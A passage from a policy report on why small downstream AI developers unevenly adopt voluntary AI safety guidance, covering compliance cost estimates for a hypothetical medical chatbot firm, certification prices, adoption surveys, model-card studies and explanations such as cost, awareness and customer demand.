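| Record the model, its data and the changes in a register and model card | 10 |
| Compare refusals before and after fine-tuning | 8 |
| Test the medical answers | 32 |
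| Secure the patient data and the model | 24 |
| Tell patients that they are dealing with AI and set up a complaints channel | 8 |
| Arrange human review and a way to shut the system down | 16 |
| Monitor the system and handle incidents, at 4 hours a month | 48 |
| **Total** | **176** |

California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2024), used a wage of $91.14 an hour for a software developer when it estimated the cost of proposed rules. At that wage, the 176 hours are worth about $16,000. The firm would also need a clinician to mark a sample of the medical answers, since nobody there can judge them. Twenty hours at an assumed $150 an hour would add $3,000.

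The total cost of $19,000 is about 6 per cent of the firm's revenue. The hours are about 3 per cent of the staff's working time, assuming each person works 1,800 hours a year. If the tasks took anywhere from half to twice as long, the cost would be between 4 and 12 per cent of revenue. The wage is high by international standards, but it leaves out benefits and office costs.

These sums would hurt a firm with thin margins, though they would not obviously make the guidance unaffordable. The refusal comparison takes eight hours, or about $730, which is a small part of the total. A firm that skips it is more likely to be unaware that it is necessary than unable to pay for it.

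The firm would pay some of the cost again whenever it moved to a newer base model. Repeating the refusal comparison and the medical tests would take 40 hours and cost about $3,600, plus the clinician's fee.

The ETSI standard would probably take longer. If its 49 requirements took six hours each on average, the firm would spend 294 hours, worth about $27,000 or 9 per cent of revenue. Some of that work overlaps with the work in the table. Six hours is also a rough average, since three people can compile an inventory in an afternoon but a tested recovery plan could take days.

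A firm a hundred times larger would have 300 staff and revenue of $30 million. Suppose that it has ten AI products and that following the guidance costs twice as much for each as for the small firm's one, because more people have to agree on everything. It would spend about $380,000, or 1.3 per cent of revenue. The small firm's share is about five times as large. The shares would be equal only if the larger firm also spent a hundred times as much, for instance because it had a hundred products that each cost as much as the small firm's one.

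Certification has clearer economies of scale, because ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, ties the length of an audit to the number of people who work with AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives 6.5 auditor days for an organisation with up to ten such people and several AI roles, and 17.5 days for one with 126 to 175 people. A firm with 150 people working with AI therefore needs less than three times as many auditor days as a firm with three, although it has fifty times as many people in scope.

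The available prices are weak evidence because they come from companies that sell certification services. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* puts the initial audit at $7,000 to $20,000. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost Breakdown by Line Item* puts a preliminary review of what a small organisation is missing at about $1,500 to $2,500. If the three-person firm paid the lowest price for each, used the same clinician and spent 300 hours of staff time (another guess, which includes the 176 hours above), the total would be about $39,000, or 13 per cent of its revenue. ISMS.online's *Certification cost* estimates that each yearly audit after that would cost £1,500 to £5,000.

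Elevate Consult's *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget* estimates a total cost of $180,000 to $320,000 for an organisation with 200 to 500 employees, which is only 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of the larger firm's revenue. The estimate is somewhat doubtful, because the article gives the cost of internal staff time as $80,000 to $150,000 in a heading but $30,000 to $80,000 in the text below it.

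An official estimate for a different set of rules also suggests that compliance costs rise much more slowly than firm size. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, from August 2025, covers California's binding rules on privacy, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. It estimates an initial cost of $6,058 to $38,225 for a small business and $6,058 to $65,312 for a typical one. In later years, a small business would pay $16,377 annually and a typical one $20,431, only 25 per cent more. These figures cannot confirm the estimates above, because the rules require different work and many of the small businesses they cover probably have more than three people.

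### Four shortages

A small developer can lack money, staff time, expertise, or the information and access that only the upstream developer has. Money can help with a shortage of staff time or expertise, though not always easily.

The three-person firm must pay for the clinician, any auditor and the computing power for its tests. Staff time is the larger burden, and it would come from the people who build and sell the product. Those hours add up to about a tenth of one full-time job, too little to justify hiring someone. The firm could pay a contractor, who would need time to learn the product and could not make the founder's decisions about acceptable risk.

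A small firm can also buy expertise, if it can recognise what it needs. Some respondents to the UK consultation warned of a skills gap and thought that experts would be hard to find. The UK government replied that it had commissioned a study of the market, which found a significant number of companies selling services relevant to the code. Both could be right, since a service that suits a bank may be too expensive for a start-up. A firm that needs both advice and certification has to pay two suppliers, because under ISO/IEC 42006 a certifier may not act as a consultant to the company it audits. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, repeats this rule.

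The shortage of information is different because often only the upstream developer has what the firm needs. The firm may want to know which harmful requests the model was trained to refuse, what the upstream developer's private tests found, or which kinds of fine-tuning damage the safeguards most. The upstream developer may keep this secret for commercial reasons, or because details of the safeguards would help people defeat them. With ten times its budget, the three-person firm could run public tests more often and hire better people to interpret them, but it would still not see the private results. A much larger customer might persuade the upstream developer to share them, because the developer would want to keep that customer's business.

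Having the weights lets the firm test and alter its open model freely, but the firm may still not know what data the model was trained on. If that data included the questions in a public medical test, a high score on the test would mean little, and the firm might have no way to tell. Some of the missing information may not exist anywhere. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre warns that even the developers of general-purpose AI do not fully understand their systems. It also concedes that a single organisation in the supply chain may not fully know or control the factors that raise risk.

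Williams and colleagues therefore make eight further recommendations to upstream developers. These include explaining which modifications are likely to increase risk, recommending tests for modified models, labelling versions clearly and, where possible, warning downstream developers whose modifications appear to have made a model more dangerous. An upstream developer that published a refusal test and the original model's score with each model would give every downstream developer a baseline for the eight-hour comparison in the table.

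## What counts as adoption and how much of it there is

Estimates of how many organisations follow AI guidance depend heavily on what counts as following it. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a government-sponsored survey, covered 418 organisations that use AI or are introducing it. Ninety-four per cent had at least one AI standard or guideline in place, but only 12 per cent reached the top tier, whose members had carried out an average of 32 or 33 of 45 recommended practices. Even the 12 per cent figure probably overstates adoption among small developers, because the survey left out organisations with fewer than 20 employees.

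### Four levels of adoption

Knowing of guidance, endorsing it, carrying it out and having that checked are different things, though surveys often merge them. At the three-person firm with the medical chatbot, the founder might know that Australia's guidance exists, or announce support for it on the firm's website. The developers might run the refusal comparison after every fine-tune, and a hospital might then send someone to inspect the results. Only carrying out the guidance is adoption in the sense that matters for risk, because a developer makes a model safer by testing or changing it.

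A firm that signs a code and changes nothing has endorsed the code but may not have adopted it. It counts as an adopter if it was already doing everything in the code, even though the code had no effect on it, but not if it signed for the publicity and ignored the contents. Canada's government lists the organisations that have signed its 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI, but both kinds of firm would look the same on that list, so counting signatories measures only endorsement.

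Other developers do what guidance recommends without having read it. For example, a developer might compare refusals before and after fine-tuning because an online tutorial included that step. The model is as safe as if the developer had found the step on a government website, so anyone estimating risk should count this developer as an adopter, but anyone judging whether the government's guidance worked should do so only if the tutorial's author got the idea from the guidance. The same goes for newcomers who adopt a practice because it comes with their tools.

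Model cards written by software are harder to classify. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face. If a fine-tuning tool accurately records the base model and training settings, the developer has to that extent documented the modification, as Williams and colleagues recommend, but may not have opened the file. Tools can even create a practice that would otherwise be rare. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 32,111 cards from 2022 and found that 639 had a section on environmental impact and that software had written 542 of those sections.

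A tool that generates cards cannot report the result of a refusal test that nobody ran, and a limitations section with nothing useful in it does not help the reader. It makes more sense to judge a generated card item by item than to accept or reject it whole, because the card can show that a developer kept records without showing that they tested anything.

An outside check may also cover less than a customer assumes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and passed its first yearly audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covers four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use and adapt foundation models. It concerns how AWS manages those services, so a customer who fine-tunes a model on Bedrock still has to find out whether the new version still refuses the requests that the original refused.

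### What organisations say they do

Fifth Quadrant ran its survey online in April and May 2025, among people who set or strongly influence their organisation's AI strategy. It asked which AI standards or guidelines the organisation had in place. Forty-six per cent reported Australia's AI Ethics Principles, 43 per cent the organisation's own rules, and 36 per cent ISO's standard for AI management systems. Thirty-three per cent reported the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which was only about seven months old at the time and which the government has since replaced with its current guidance. Seventeen per cent reported NIST's framework.

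Many respondents who said they had a standard in place seem to have meant something weaker than carrying it out. Fifth Quadrant sorted the organisations into four tiers by score. In the lowest tier, 81 per cent said they had a standard or guideline in place, but the average organisation had carried out only four or five of the 45 practices. These organisations may have counted a standard as in place once someone had circulated it.

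The figure for the ISO standard is also hard to take literally. It would amount to about 150 of the 418 organisations, but the certifier BSI issued its first certificate under the standard, to KPMG Australia, only in November 2024. Other certifiers were active too, but it is very unlikely that 36 per cent of the organisations were certified within five months of that. Some may have used the standard privately, as it allows, and others may have confused it with an older ISO standard. The dedicated standard for bodies that audit AI management systems was not released until July 2025, according to iTeh Standards.

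A worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would help measure adoption, but ISO's annual survey did not provide one for 2024. The standard is not among the 16 listed in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the results.

A different weakness of Fifth Quadrant's overall score is that plans count towards it. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has carried out and one for each it intends to carry out. An organisation that planned to carry out every practice but had not yet carried out any would score 50 out of 100. That is above the average of 43 and just enough to enter the second-highest tier, "Implementing".

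Scores rise modestly with size. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees averaged 40 and those with 1,000 or more averaged 47. Without the plans, the smaller group had carried out 13 practices on average and the larger group 16. The share scoring at least 50 differed more, at 28 per cent against 45 per cent. The margin of error on that 17-point difference would be about 13 points either way if the two groups were random samples, but they came from an online panel. These results support the premise that organisations with fewer resources adopt less, but they give little indication of how strongly it holds among very small developers, because even the smallest organisation in the survey had almost seven times as many staff as the three-person firm.

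Respondents also tended to give more favourable answers to general statements than to questions about specific practices. About 80 per cent agreed that they had a timely process through which people could challenge their AI systems or the outcomes, but only 36 per cent reported having developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some of the others may handle complaints informally, which could be adequate in a small organisation. The gap on testing is harder to explain away. 54 per cent gave themselves at least eight out of ten for rigorous and regular testing, while 34 per cent had conducted it.

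Fifth Quadrant found its largest gap between confidence and practice in human oversight, at 35 percentage points, but that figure partly reflects which questions it compared. It set the 58 per cent of organisations that were confident about human control and intervention against the 23 per cent that had special controls for self-learning or autonomous systems. A closer match would be the 37 per cent that had mechanisms for people to intervene in AI decisions, which gives a gap of 21 points. All these figures are self-reported, so the gap between what organisations claim and what an auditor would find could be larger.

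The answers about suppliers are relevant to anyone who builds on another company's model. About two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21 per cent of the whole sample had assessed a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a third-party or opaque model. Even if every organisation that had done so was a vendor customer, that would be fewer than a third of vendor customers.

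A second Australian survey includes much smaller firms. Each month, Fifth Quadrant collects responses from 400 small and medium-sized businesses, including some with no employees, for the government's AI adoption tracker. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* sets out the questions. "Adoption" in the tracker's title means using AI, and its awareness question covers AI products such as chatbots. The tracker therefore does not measure how many small firms know that guidance exists, which is the first thing one would want to know about a developer like the imagined maker of the school app.

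The tracker asks which responsible practices a business has in place, but the wording combines what firms do with what they intend to do. One option reads "We/We will regularly test our AI systems to ensure they work as intended", so a firm that already tests and a firm that only plans to could both tick it. Another option is being committed to best-practice guidelines, which measures endorsement rather than practice. Firms that only intend to use AI within 12 months also answer the question.

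In the December 2025 to February 2026 results, 43 per cent of the businesses used AI to some extent. Saadeldin (2026) reported in *AI adoption insights* that about half of current users checked AI outputs before they affected customers, the most common safeguard. Far fewer told customers about their use of AI or had a formal way for customers to raise concerns. The figure of about half excludes firms that had not started using AI, but it is probably still too high because current users could have ticked practices they only planned. Many firms would also adopt this modest safeguard without any guidance, since few want to send a customer an obvious mistake.

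Together, the two surveys suggest that partial adoption is common among ordinary businesses and thorough adoption is rare. The same company ran both, so they do not independently confirm each other. Companies that sell compliance products have their own adoption figures, but a percentage published without the sample and the question asked could refer to any of the four levels and is not worth using.

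### What model cards reveal

Researchers can read public model cards without relying on developers' self-reports, so documentation is the easiest part of the guidance to observe, at least for developers who publish their models.

When Liang and colleagues collected their data in October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models. About 43 per cent of them had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3 per cent of the cards, but only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent had one on evaluation. Only about 7 per cent of all models on the hub had a section on limitations. The shares of cards with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling over time.

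The same team tested whether better documentation made a model more popular. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 well-used models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that it left alone. Downloads rose by 2.2 per cent among the 26 models in the first batch, about the same as in the comparison group, and by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent) among the 16 in the second.

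Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could have produced the difference. The experiment is some evidence that a good card attracts users, but not enough for a developer to count on it.

Cards have since become more common. Laufer and colleagues found them for 67 per cent of models in 2025, and almost always for models with a known parent or derivative. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's. A shorter card can be adequate if it links to the parent's card for details that have not changed. But readers may then also rely on the parent's safety results, which may no longer hold after fine-tuning.

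Estimates of how many model cards cover safety differ widely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety terms. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards for completeness across 11 topics. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered many more models, using software that turns a model's public information into a standard list of fields.

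| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models, October 2022 | Limitations section | 39.0% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Safety evaluation, often superficial | about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific content | 75.2% |
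| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Limitations field | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Safety-risk field | 9.8% |

Some of the spread comes from the samples, since the most popular models tend to have fuller model cards than the rest of the hub, but the methods matter at least as much. A single sentence warning that a model may produce harmful content can satisfy a keyword search. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety sections often consist of such disclaimers and leave out how anyone tested the model or where it failed.

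The software that Erfan and colleagues used probably errs in the other direction, missing much of what developers had written. It gave every model a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content, which is far too few to be believable on a hub where the median card has over 200 words. The true share of reasonably popular models with useful safety information is likely to be between 10 and 75 per cent. None of the measures in the table separately counts comparisons between a modified model and the original on the same refusal test, which is the item that matters most after a modification.

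Popularity seems to matter less among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between downloads and the number of governance terms in the documentation of the 500 leading models. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the top 100 cards were fuller than average, because all 500 models were already very popular. The developer's identity predicted the number of terms much better. For example, cards from Meta and Google had more safety terms than those for Qwen models. This suggests that documentation reflects each organisation's habits more than demand from users. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face and found that documentation and tutorials came up in 72 threads, and bias and moderation in only four.

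Chae and colleagues also counted acceptable use policies. Downstream developers need these to follow the advice to choose a model with a responsible use policy. The researchers counted one for only 21.2 per cent of the 500 models. They excluded Qwen models, another 19.2 per cent of the sample, because Qwen's usage policy appears in neither its model cards nor its licences. Including them would almost double the share, but a developer who read only the model card would not learn that the policy exists.

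Some kinds of disclosure have declined even as model cards have become more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8 per cent in 2025. The share of downloads going to models with no documented licence rose from 17.3 to 31.2 per cent. These figures are weighted by downloads, so they partly reflect a shift to different kinds of model. Still, a developer who starts from a popular model today is less likely to be able to find out what data it was trained on.

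Documentation is an imperfect guide to practice. A count of model cards will miss a developer who tests a model thoroughly but publishes nothing, and will include one who copies a paragraph about safety from another card without testing anything.

### The developers nobody observes

Scaffolding is harder to study than fine-tuning because an agent may have no model card of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) partly fills this gap with detailed information on 30 agents, including what is known about their evaluation and safety. It deliberately covers highly agentic, widely used products because these were judged likely to have the greatest effect. That makes sense for studying the agents most people use, but the sample excludes hobbyists' agents and cannot represent the millions of people who may be building scaffolding. Published safety information also omits any tests that companies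 kept private.

This evidence would barely cover the three-person firm. The firm is too small for the Responsible AI Index. It does not publish its model, so researchers have no model card to read. If it did, the model would need more than 100 downloads to enter the sample used by Erfan and colleagues, who excluded about 97 per cent of the models on the hub. The government's tracker could include the firm, but researchers could not use the answers to tell a firm that had modified a medical model from a café that uses a chatbot to write menus.

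The model-card studies also miss API customers and hobbyists who publish nothing. An upstream provider may be able to see some of its API customers' tests, but those tests don't show whether the customers read any guidance or keep records elsewhere. The surveys depend on people who agree to answer, and those with no interest in responsible AI may be less willing to spend 15 minutes doing so.

Nobody can give a credible uptake figure for small downstream developers. Wide and thorough adoption is unlikely, since it is rare even among larger organisations, but the available evidence is too weak to tell whether uptake is closer to 2 per cent or 20 per cent. It also doesn't show how many developers don't follow the guidance because they have never heard of it.

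Researchers could measure part of this directly for public models by running the same refusal test on a random sample of fine-tunes, including obscure ones, and on their parent models. They could then ask the developers whether they had made the comparison themselves. This would show how many models had lost safeguards and how many developers knew. For models behind an API, the upstream provider would have to run the test or give researchers access.

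## Why small firms adopt voluntary standards unevenly

Small firms mostly adopt voluntary standards less often than large ones. In the UK, 31 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees have a formal cyber security policy, compared with 89 per cent of those with 250 or more, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). But the gap nearly disappears for some practices, such as backing up data, and a few very small firms adopt demanding standards early. Lack of money explains only part of this pattern.

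### When adoption pays

Suppose a firm knows about a standard and cares only about its profit. It adopts the standard if

*S* + *L* + *P* > *F* + *v* × *n*,

where both sides are amounts of money per year.

*S* is the profit on sales the firm would not otherwise make, such as sales to a hospital that buys only from suppliers who follow the standard. *L* is the losses the firm itself avoids, such as refunds, downtime and customers who leave after an incident. *P* is legal protection, the reduction in the damages, fines and legal fees the firm expects to pay. These might fall because incidents are rarer, or because a court accepts the standard as evidence of reasonable care. *L* and *P* are averages over what might happen, so removing a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 is worth $1,000.

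On the other side, *F* is the fixed cost, which is the same for a firm of any size. Someone has to read the guidance and write a policy whether it covers three people or three hundred. The rest of the cost grows with the firm's size, *n*, which could be measured in products, customers, or dollars of revenue, and *v* is the cost of each extra unit.

The three-person firm with the medical chatbot would spend an estimated $19,000 on following the guidance in its first year. Suppose that $15,000 is fixed and $4,000 grows in proportion to revenue. The fixed part is 5 per cent of the firm's $300,000 revenue, but would be only 0.5 per cent for a firm ten times as large. If the guidance brought every firm benefits worth 2 per cent of revenue, the benefits would exceed the costs only for firms with revenue above $2.25 million, so smaller firms would turn it down.

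A firm that adopts guidance only when doing so benefits the firm can overlook harm to other people. If its chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient suffers the injury, and the firm loses money only if clinics leave or somebody sues. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, most of them at start-ups. One, from a very small health diagnostics company, considered its model's blind spots "low risk" because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The patient or an insurer would presumably pay the difference.

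The law can bring that harm back into the calculation through *P*, by making the firm pay for it. Customers can do the same through *S*, by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores the harm. The law works less well against small firms, because a court cannot collect more than an uninsured firm owns.

In a hypothetical example, the three-person firm has 20 clinics as customers, and each brings in $10,000 a year after the cost of serving it. Without the guidance, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an incident that does $2 million of harm to patients. Following the guidance halves that chance. An incident would drive away half the clinics, costing the firm $100,000, and injured patients could claim at most another $100,000, because that is all the firm owns. *L* is then worth $1,000 and *P* at most $1,000, so the firm would spend $19,000 to gain at most $2,000. The expected harm to patients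 would fall by $20,000, which is more than the guidance costs to follow.

New customers could change the result, since two new clinics would more than cover the additional $17,000 a year the firm needs. A firm that cared only about profit could also sensibly do just the cheapest part of the guidance, the refusal comparison, and ignore the rest. The comparison costs about $730 and an incident would cost the firm up to $200,000, so the comparison pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 0.4 percentage points.

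### How much size matters

The UK survey is useful because it covers specific practices in a random sample that includes very small firms. Between August and December 2025, interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses, 1,154 of which had fewer than ten employees.

| Share of UK businesses that | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the government's "10 Steps" cyber guidance | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
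| Know its voluntary code for software suppliers | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |
| Have a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviewed risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

The figures for the largest businesses are the least certain, because only 155 took part and about half of those answered the questions on awareness. But the pattern is the same in every row, which supports the premise that organisations with fewer resources adopt less.

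The gap is much narrower for some technical measures. Among all businesses, 88 per cent keep backups and 81 per cent have up-to-date malware protection, compared with 90 and 93 per cent of large businesses. Both measures often come with ordinary software, so the fixed cost is low, and both protect the firm itself. Training, by contrast, takes staff time, and people in a very small firm may feel little need for a written policy.

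Most small firms also report losing little from a breach. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and for 95 per cent of micro and small businesses it was £4,000 or less. These are the firms' own estimates, and a survey of this size can easily miss rare disasters. An unsafe medical answer from an AI product mainly harms the patient rather than the firm, so following AI guidance probably prevents even smaller losses for a small firm than following cyber guidance that costs the same.

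Adoption can also be temporary. Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share with a formal policy fell from 59 to 52 per cent in a year, and the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48 to 41 per cent. Both shares had risen the year before. Different firms answer the survey each year, so some of the decline may be due to chance, but firms may well drop a standard they found worthwhile a year earlier.

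Evidence on AI developers themselves is more limited. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 AI start-ups and received 225 responses in early 2021, a response rate of about 6 per cent. Almost half of the firms had fewer than 11 employees. About 75 per cent of firms with more than 50 employees had a set of ethical AI principles, compared with 60 per cent of smaller firms.

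That gap does not appear in the regressions, which compare firms with fewer than 11 employees with all the others. With controls for location and ties to technology firms, the smallest start-ups were 4 percentage points more likely to have principles, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Size may matter only among the larger start-ups, or the sample may be too small to show its effect. Writing a set of principles also takes little effort, so under the condition we would expect a small gap.

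ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and ISO 14001, its counterpart for environmental management, are decades old. More than a million organisations have adopted ISO 9001. ISO's annual survey does not break certificates down by firm size, so researchers have to study size country by country. Smithers' *ISO 9001 Certification Motivations and Realized Benefits* reports that Bravi and Murmura found significant differences in how large Italian firms and small and medium-sized ones implemented ISO 9001. All the firms in their study were already certified, so it does not measure how many firms adopt the standard.

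The content of these standards suggests another reason for a size gap. As Tarí, Molina-Azorín and Heras (2012) explain in *Benefits of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 standards*, both standards require a firm to formalise and document its processes, but neither measures its products or environmental results. Documentation helps a firm of 300, where people who have never met depend on each other's work, much more than it helps a firm of three. The firms that Hopkins and Booth studied mostly relied on informal conversation and wrote little down, which is risky when somebody leaves but does no harm until then. The benefits per employee may therefore rise with firm size while the costs per employee fall.

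### Why small firms hold back

The condition assumes that a firm knows about the standard, has time to consider it and judges the costs and benefits correctly. Many small firms may not meet all three assumptions, so low adoption has several possible explanations besides cost.

Cost is still an obstacle. One start-up that Hopkins and Booth interviewed, which trained its model on videos of dogs, could not afford to train a model several times and release the best version, a common precaution at large companies. It kept old versions of its models and data only because it had won cloud credits from Google. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a small survey about the EU's AI Act, nine of the 15 respondents named cost and effort as an obstacle to getting their data ready.

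Practices that take little effort can spread without much reward. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that about 80 per cent had adopted at least one responsible AI practice despite weak incentives. The most common, at 47 per cent, was considering and protecting data privacy.

Cost is hard to assess as an explanation because people may call something too expensive when they mean that it isn't worth the price, or when they don't know the price. DSIT asked 267 businesses without cyber insurance why they had none. Thirty-nine per cent were not aware of it, 34 per cent said it was not a budgetary priority and 19 per cent called it too expensive. If none of the unaware firms gave price as a reason, 31 per cent of the others did. So price matters to a substantial minority of firms that know about the insurance, but more firms never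 consider it because they are unaware of it.

Some small firms also don't know that guidance exists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a guide for small businesses, but only 13 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees had heard of it when an interviewer named it. Among AI developers, *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries and found that familiarity with government initiatives varied by role and region.

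Awareness seems to be improving. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but most participants in later studies did. Official guidance can contribute to this awareness. One of the studies found that Australia's AI Ethics Principles had shaped awareness among practitioners there. Even so, a developer can know that AI safety matters without knowing that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

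Businesses that know of guidance do not always act on it. In the UK, 58 per cent of businesses recognised at least one piece of government cyber guidance. Of these, 46 per cent had done nothing as a result and 38 per cent had changed something, which is about 22 per cent of all businesses. Among businesses that knew of some guidance, 36 per cent of those with fewer than ten employees had made a change, compared with 49 per cent of medium-sized ones. That gap is smaller than the gap in awareness of most of the schemes, which suggests that lack of awareness explains much of the difference in how often small and medium-sized firms act on guidance. Some businesses also do what guidance recommends without having heard of it. Twenty-four per cent had controls in all five areas covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, but only 17 per cent recognised its name.

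A firm that knows about the guidance may still have no customer who asks for it. Only 11 per cent of UK businesses require their suppliers to hold any cyber security standard or accreditation. But among large businesses, the share rose from 21 to 41 per cent in a year. One small technology firm was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it". Tarí, Molina-Azorín and Heras note that customers have made two older standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, compulsory in practice in some sectors.

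AI start-ups may respond to large partners in a similar way. Bessen and colleagues found that start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 7 to 39). They were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of those principles, and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, suggests that the larger partner has a motive to encourage this, since a start-up's biased AI may put it at risk too.

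The link could also run the other way, as Bessen and colleagues acknowledge, because technology firms may prefer to share data with start-ups that already have principles. Their regressions explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in which start-ups have principles. Pressure from investors looks like an even less reliable driver of adoption. The paper's abstract links later-stage funding to having principles, but in the simplest comparisons start-ups with such funding were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The link was positive only in combination with funding received before the end of 2019.

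Somebody has to consider a standard, however worthwhile it is, and in a small firm that person is usually the owner or a senior manager. In 56 per cent of UK businesses with fewer than ten employees, the person who answered as most responsible for cyber security was the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. Only 3 per cent had somebody in a dedicated IT role. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) makes the same point about the AI Act, which becomes a job for management in firms without a legal department. Deng and colleagues review work by Crockett and others in which people in small firms saw the value of testing their models for bias but, under pressure to survive, had little capacity to do it.

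When small firms say they have no time, they often mean that the work is not important enough. Thirty per cent of the smallest businesses told DSIT that cyber security was a low priority, though their owners presumably make time for work they consider necessary, such as tax returns. However, Hopkins and Booth noted that practitioners in smaller organisations generally have more power to make decisions than those at large technology companies. If one of the three people at the medical chatbot firm became convinced that the refusal comparison mattered, the firm might be running it the following week.

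Some developers know about guidance but doubt that it applies to them. Hopkins and Booth often heard "we don't do ML" (machine learning) from organisations that advertised it in their marketing, and several of these organisations declined an interview for that reason. Eight of the 17 people they interviewed said that the EU's data protection law and similar legislation had not substantially affected their work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title expresses the same doubt, studied developers who were not already enthusiasts for responsible AI (RAI). Its first phase drew on meetings and a handful of interviews at one technology organisation.

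Small developers are sometimes unsure who is responsible for safety. Five of the interviewees in 2021 relied on a human user to catch their model's mistakes. A downstream developer can also assume that the upstream developer has already dealt with safety. Official wording does not always help either. Small firms and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the terms of the EU AI Act, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), and some small businesses in the UK survey felt that cyber guidance was written for larger organisations.

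A small firm's doubts about the guidance can be justified, since a shop that uses a model to rank shirts has less to check than a firm that uses one to answer medical questions. Firms with doubts can still care about the risks. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were seriously worried about releasing a biased model, but none had an effective way to test for fairness.

Finally, a firm might wait for binding rules. If a law with different requirements could arrive next year, a firm that adopts voluntary guidance now risks paying the fixed cost twice. Firms have some reason to wait, since Australia replaced its voluntary standard about a year after publishing it and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. In *From Obligation to Specification*, seven of the 15 respondents (47 per cent) spent less than ten hours a month mapping and checking their legal obligations, while organisations expected to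 spend more in future. These results are consistent with waiting, but the sample is small.

There is better evidence that expected regulation encourages firms to act. Deng and colleagues list compliance with existing and future rules among the four main arguments that practitioners use to win support for responsible AI work. The other three are reduced effort, long-term profit and reputation, and user demand. But the argument from regulation works best in organisations that already have legal and compliance staff. The same expected law could therefore prompt a large firm to prepare and a small one to wait.

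### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and there isn't enough evidence to rank them with any confidence. How much each one matters probably depends on what the guidance recommends. Cost alone could explain why the three-person firm has no ISO certificate for AI management, but it is a less likely reason for skipping the refusal comparison.

Changing one thing at a time and seeing whether developers start running the refusal comparison would be more informative than asking firms for their reasons. Surveys will not settle why adoption is uneven, because people are bad at explaining why they did not do something they had never considered.

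| Explanation | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pay for the hours and computing power | Firms that already knew the guidance start to follow it |
| Not knowing | Send the guidance and nothing else | More recipients than non-recipients follow it |
| No customer demand | Have a buyer ask for the test result | Suppliers run the test at their own expense |
| Scarce attention | Send somebody to run the test | This works better than the same value in cash |
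| Doubt that it applies | Show developers their own model's refusals before and after fine-tuning | Those who see a drop test their next model too |
| Waiting for rules | Guarantee that work done now will count under later rules | Firms stop waiting and adopt |

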